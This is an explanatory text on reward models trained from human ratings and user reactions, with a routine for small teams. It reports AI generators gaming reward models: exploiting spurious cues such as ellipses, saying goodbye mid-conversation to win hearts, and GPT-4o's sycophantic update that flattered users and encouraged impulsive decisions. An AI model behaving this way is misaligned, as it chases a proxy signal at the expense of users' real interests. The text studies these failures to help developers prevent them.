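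The example is extreme because the final 7 identified the mistakes perfectly. But the same thing happened in a second experiment, where every label was correct but nearly all the invalid grids happened to repeat a number among their last nine cells. The reward model learned to use repetition to identify invalid grids and classified 99.9% of the test grids correctly. The generator learned to avoid repetition, but 92.8% of its non-repeating grids were still invalid.

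A generator can also exploit a reward model trained on human annotations of real text. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on translations in which experts had marked the errors. This model gave an ellipsis ("...") a score close to the maximum. By the end of the generator's training, more than three quarters of its translations contained one.

Small datasets contain many such accidents. In the constructed dataset, raters approved 60% of texts, so a phrase that appears in only five texts has a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance of appearing only in approved ones. If a thousand different phrases each appear five times, about 78 will look like perfect signs of quality. An L2 penalty keeps their weights small. The editing tests described earlier can catch the phrases a developer thinks to try, but the generator tries far more texts than any developer can.

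### Rewarding users' reactions

Companies with many users can collect yes-or-no feedback without hiring raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a set of a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict which messages had received a heart. A message without a heart counted as a 0, whether the user disliked it or never thought of reacting.

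Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely predicted the rate at which users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to maximise the score.

It then did so with a 70-billion-parameter generator. In each round, the generator wrote four texts per prompt and trained on the best one, with a penalty for drifting. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

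| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in predicted helpfulness | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart to a friendly goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The generator learned to say goodbye more often. At the higher weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

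Real users did give 28% more hearts (about 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1), so this wasn't overoptimisation of hearts. The reward model predicted hearts correctly, but hearts were a poor measure of helpfulness. A larger dataset of hearts wouldn't have fixed that, but a separate question about helpfulness could at least show the developer any loss of helpfulness. As a stronger remedy than weights, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when predicted helpfulness is also high.

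#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers, which people sometimes favour.

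This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A final user test can't reveal that the people in the training data rewarded the wrong thing if the test users reward it too.

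A team with 800 ratings has the same problem on a smaller scale if all its raters are beginners, so an expert should check a sample of the new outputs.

### Training on the labels directly

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the generator on the rated texts themselves. *KTO*, by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), does this with one yes-or-no label per text and no pairs. For each text, it measures how much likelier the text has become since training began:

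r = log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Training then pushes r above a reference point z, the generator's overall drift, for helpful texts and below it for unhelpful ones. The loss flattens at both ends, so texts far from z in either direction have little effect on training. Reported results match or exceed those of direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

The developer could run KTO directly on the 480 helpful and 320 unhelpful texts in the constructed training set. But this would not provide scores for new texts, and the developer would first have to reduce each multi-label record to a single yes or no.

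Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) show one way of making that reduction in *GOODPOINT*. They wanted a generator to give useful comments on scientific papers. They took their labels from authors' replies to reviewers at a machine learning conference. GPT-4.1 recorded whether the authors accepted each comment as valid and whether they promised to act on it, and a comment counted as successful only if both were true.

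The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter generator to imitate successful comments on about 6,000 papers. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse comments, including some worse ones that they had deliberately made vague or unkind.

| Generator | Predicted success | Match with comments several reviewers made (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 0.068 |
| After imitation | 9.2% | 0.108 |
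| After training on pairs | 14.7% | 0.087 |

The second stage raised predicted success but moved the comments further from what human reviewers had independently agreed on. Predicted success comes partly from a model trained to guess authors' replies, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any reward model. Thirteen researchers who received comments on their own papers found the final generator's comments more helpful than the original's, but they didn't rate comments from the generator trained only by imitation.

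Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that generators trained directly on preferences can also overoptimise, getting worse as they drift, often before finishing one pass over the data. Without a reward model, a developer can't check whether predicted reward is diverging from human ratings and must rely on the ratings alone.

### A routine for a small project

A team with 800 rated texts should assume that its reward model is reliable only near those texts. The team can therefore use the model to change the generator slightly, ask people whether they prefer the new output, and continue only if they do.

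1. The developer starts with best-of-4 on about 60 new questions. Raters compare the chosen text with a random one from the same four, without knowing which is which.
2. If they prefer the chosen text clearly more than half the time, the developer tries best-of-16, or begins reinforcement learning with a small learning rate and saves a copy of the generator at regular intervals.
3. After each short stretch of training, raters give the usual verdict and labels for about 100 new outputs.
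4. The developer adds most of these to the training set, refits the reward model on old and new ratings together, and keeps the rest for testing.
5. Raters also compare the new generator's answers with the previous version's on the same questions. Training stops when they no longer prefer the new ones.

The first comparison needs a clear result before the developer starts reinforcement learning. If raters choose the selected text in 40 of 60 pairs, the confidence interval runs from 54% to 77%, which is clear enough to proceed. If they choose it in only 33, the reward model may be no better than chance, and reinforcement learning would amplify its errors. When both texts in a pair are the same, the developer should draw another random text.

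Refitting matters because the first ratings didn't cover the generator's new habits. If the generator has begun to end every explanation with a cheerful summary, the original 800 texts may contain only a handful of examples, while the 100 newly rated ones will contain dozens. The separate labels are especially useful here. If approval has stalled while "clear" keeps rising and "accurate" is falling, the developer knows that the generator has been gaining clarity by giving up accuracy. Pang and colleagues also list repeated human annotation among the possible fixes for reward gaming.

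Each round takes little rater time. With the timings assumed earlier for long texts, raters need about 2.6 hours to give 100 outputs a verdict and three labels each, and about two hours to make 60 comparisons.

A hundred verdicts are too few to detect a small change in the approval rate. A rise from 65 approvals in one round to 70 in the next could easily be chance. The paired comparison in the last step is more sensitive, though it can also miss a small gain. If the raters are split evenly between two versions of the generator, the developer should keep the earlier one, because its outputs have drifted less from the texts that people rated.
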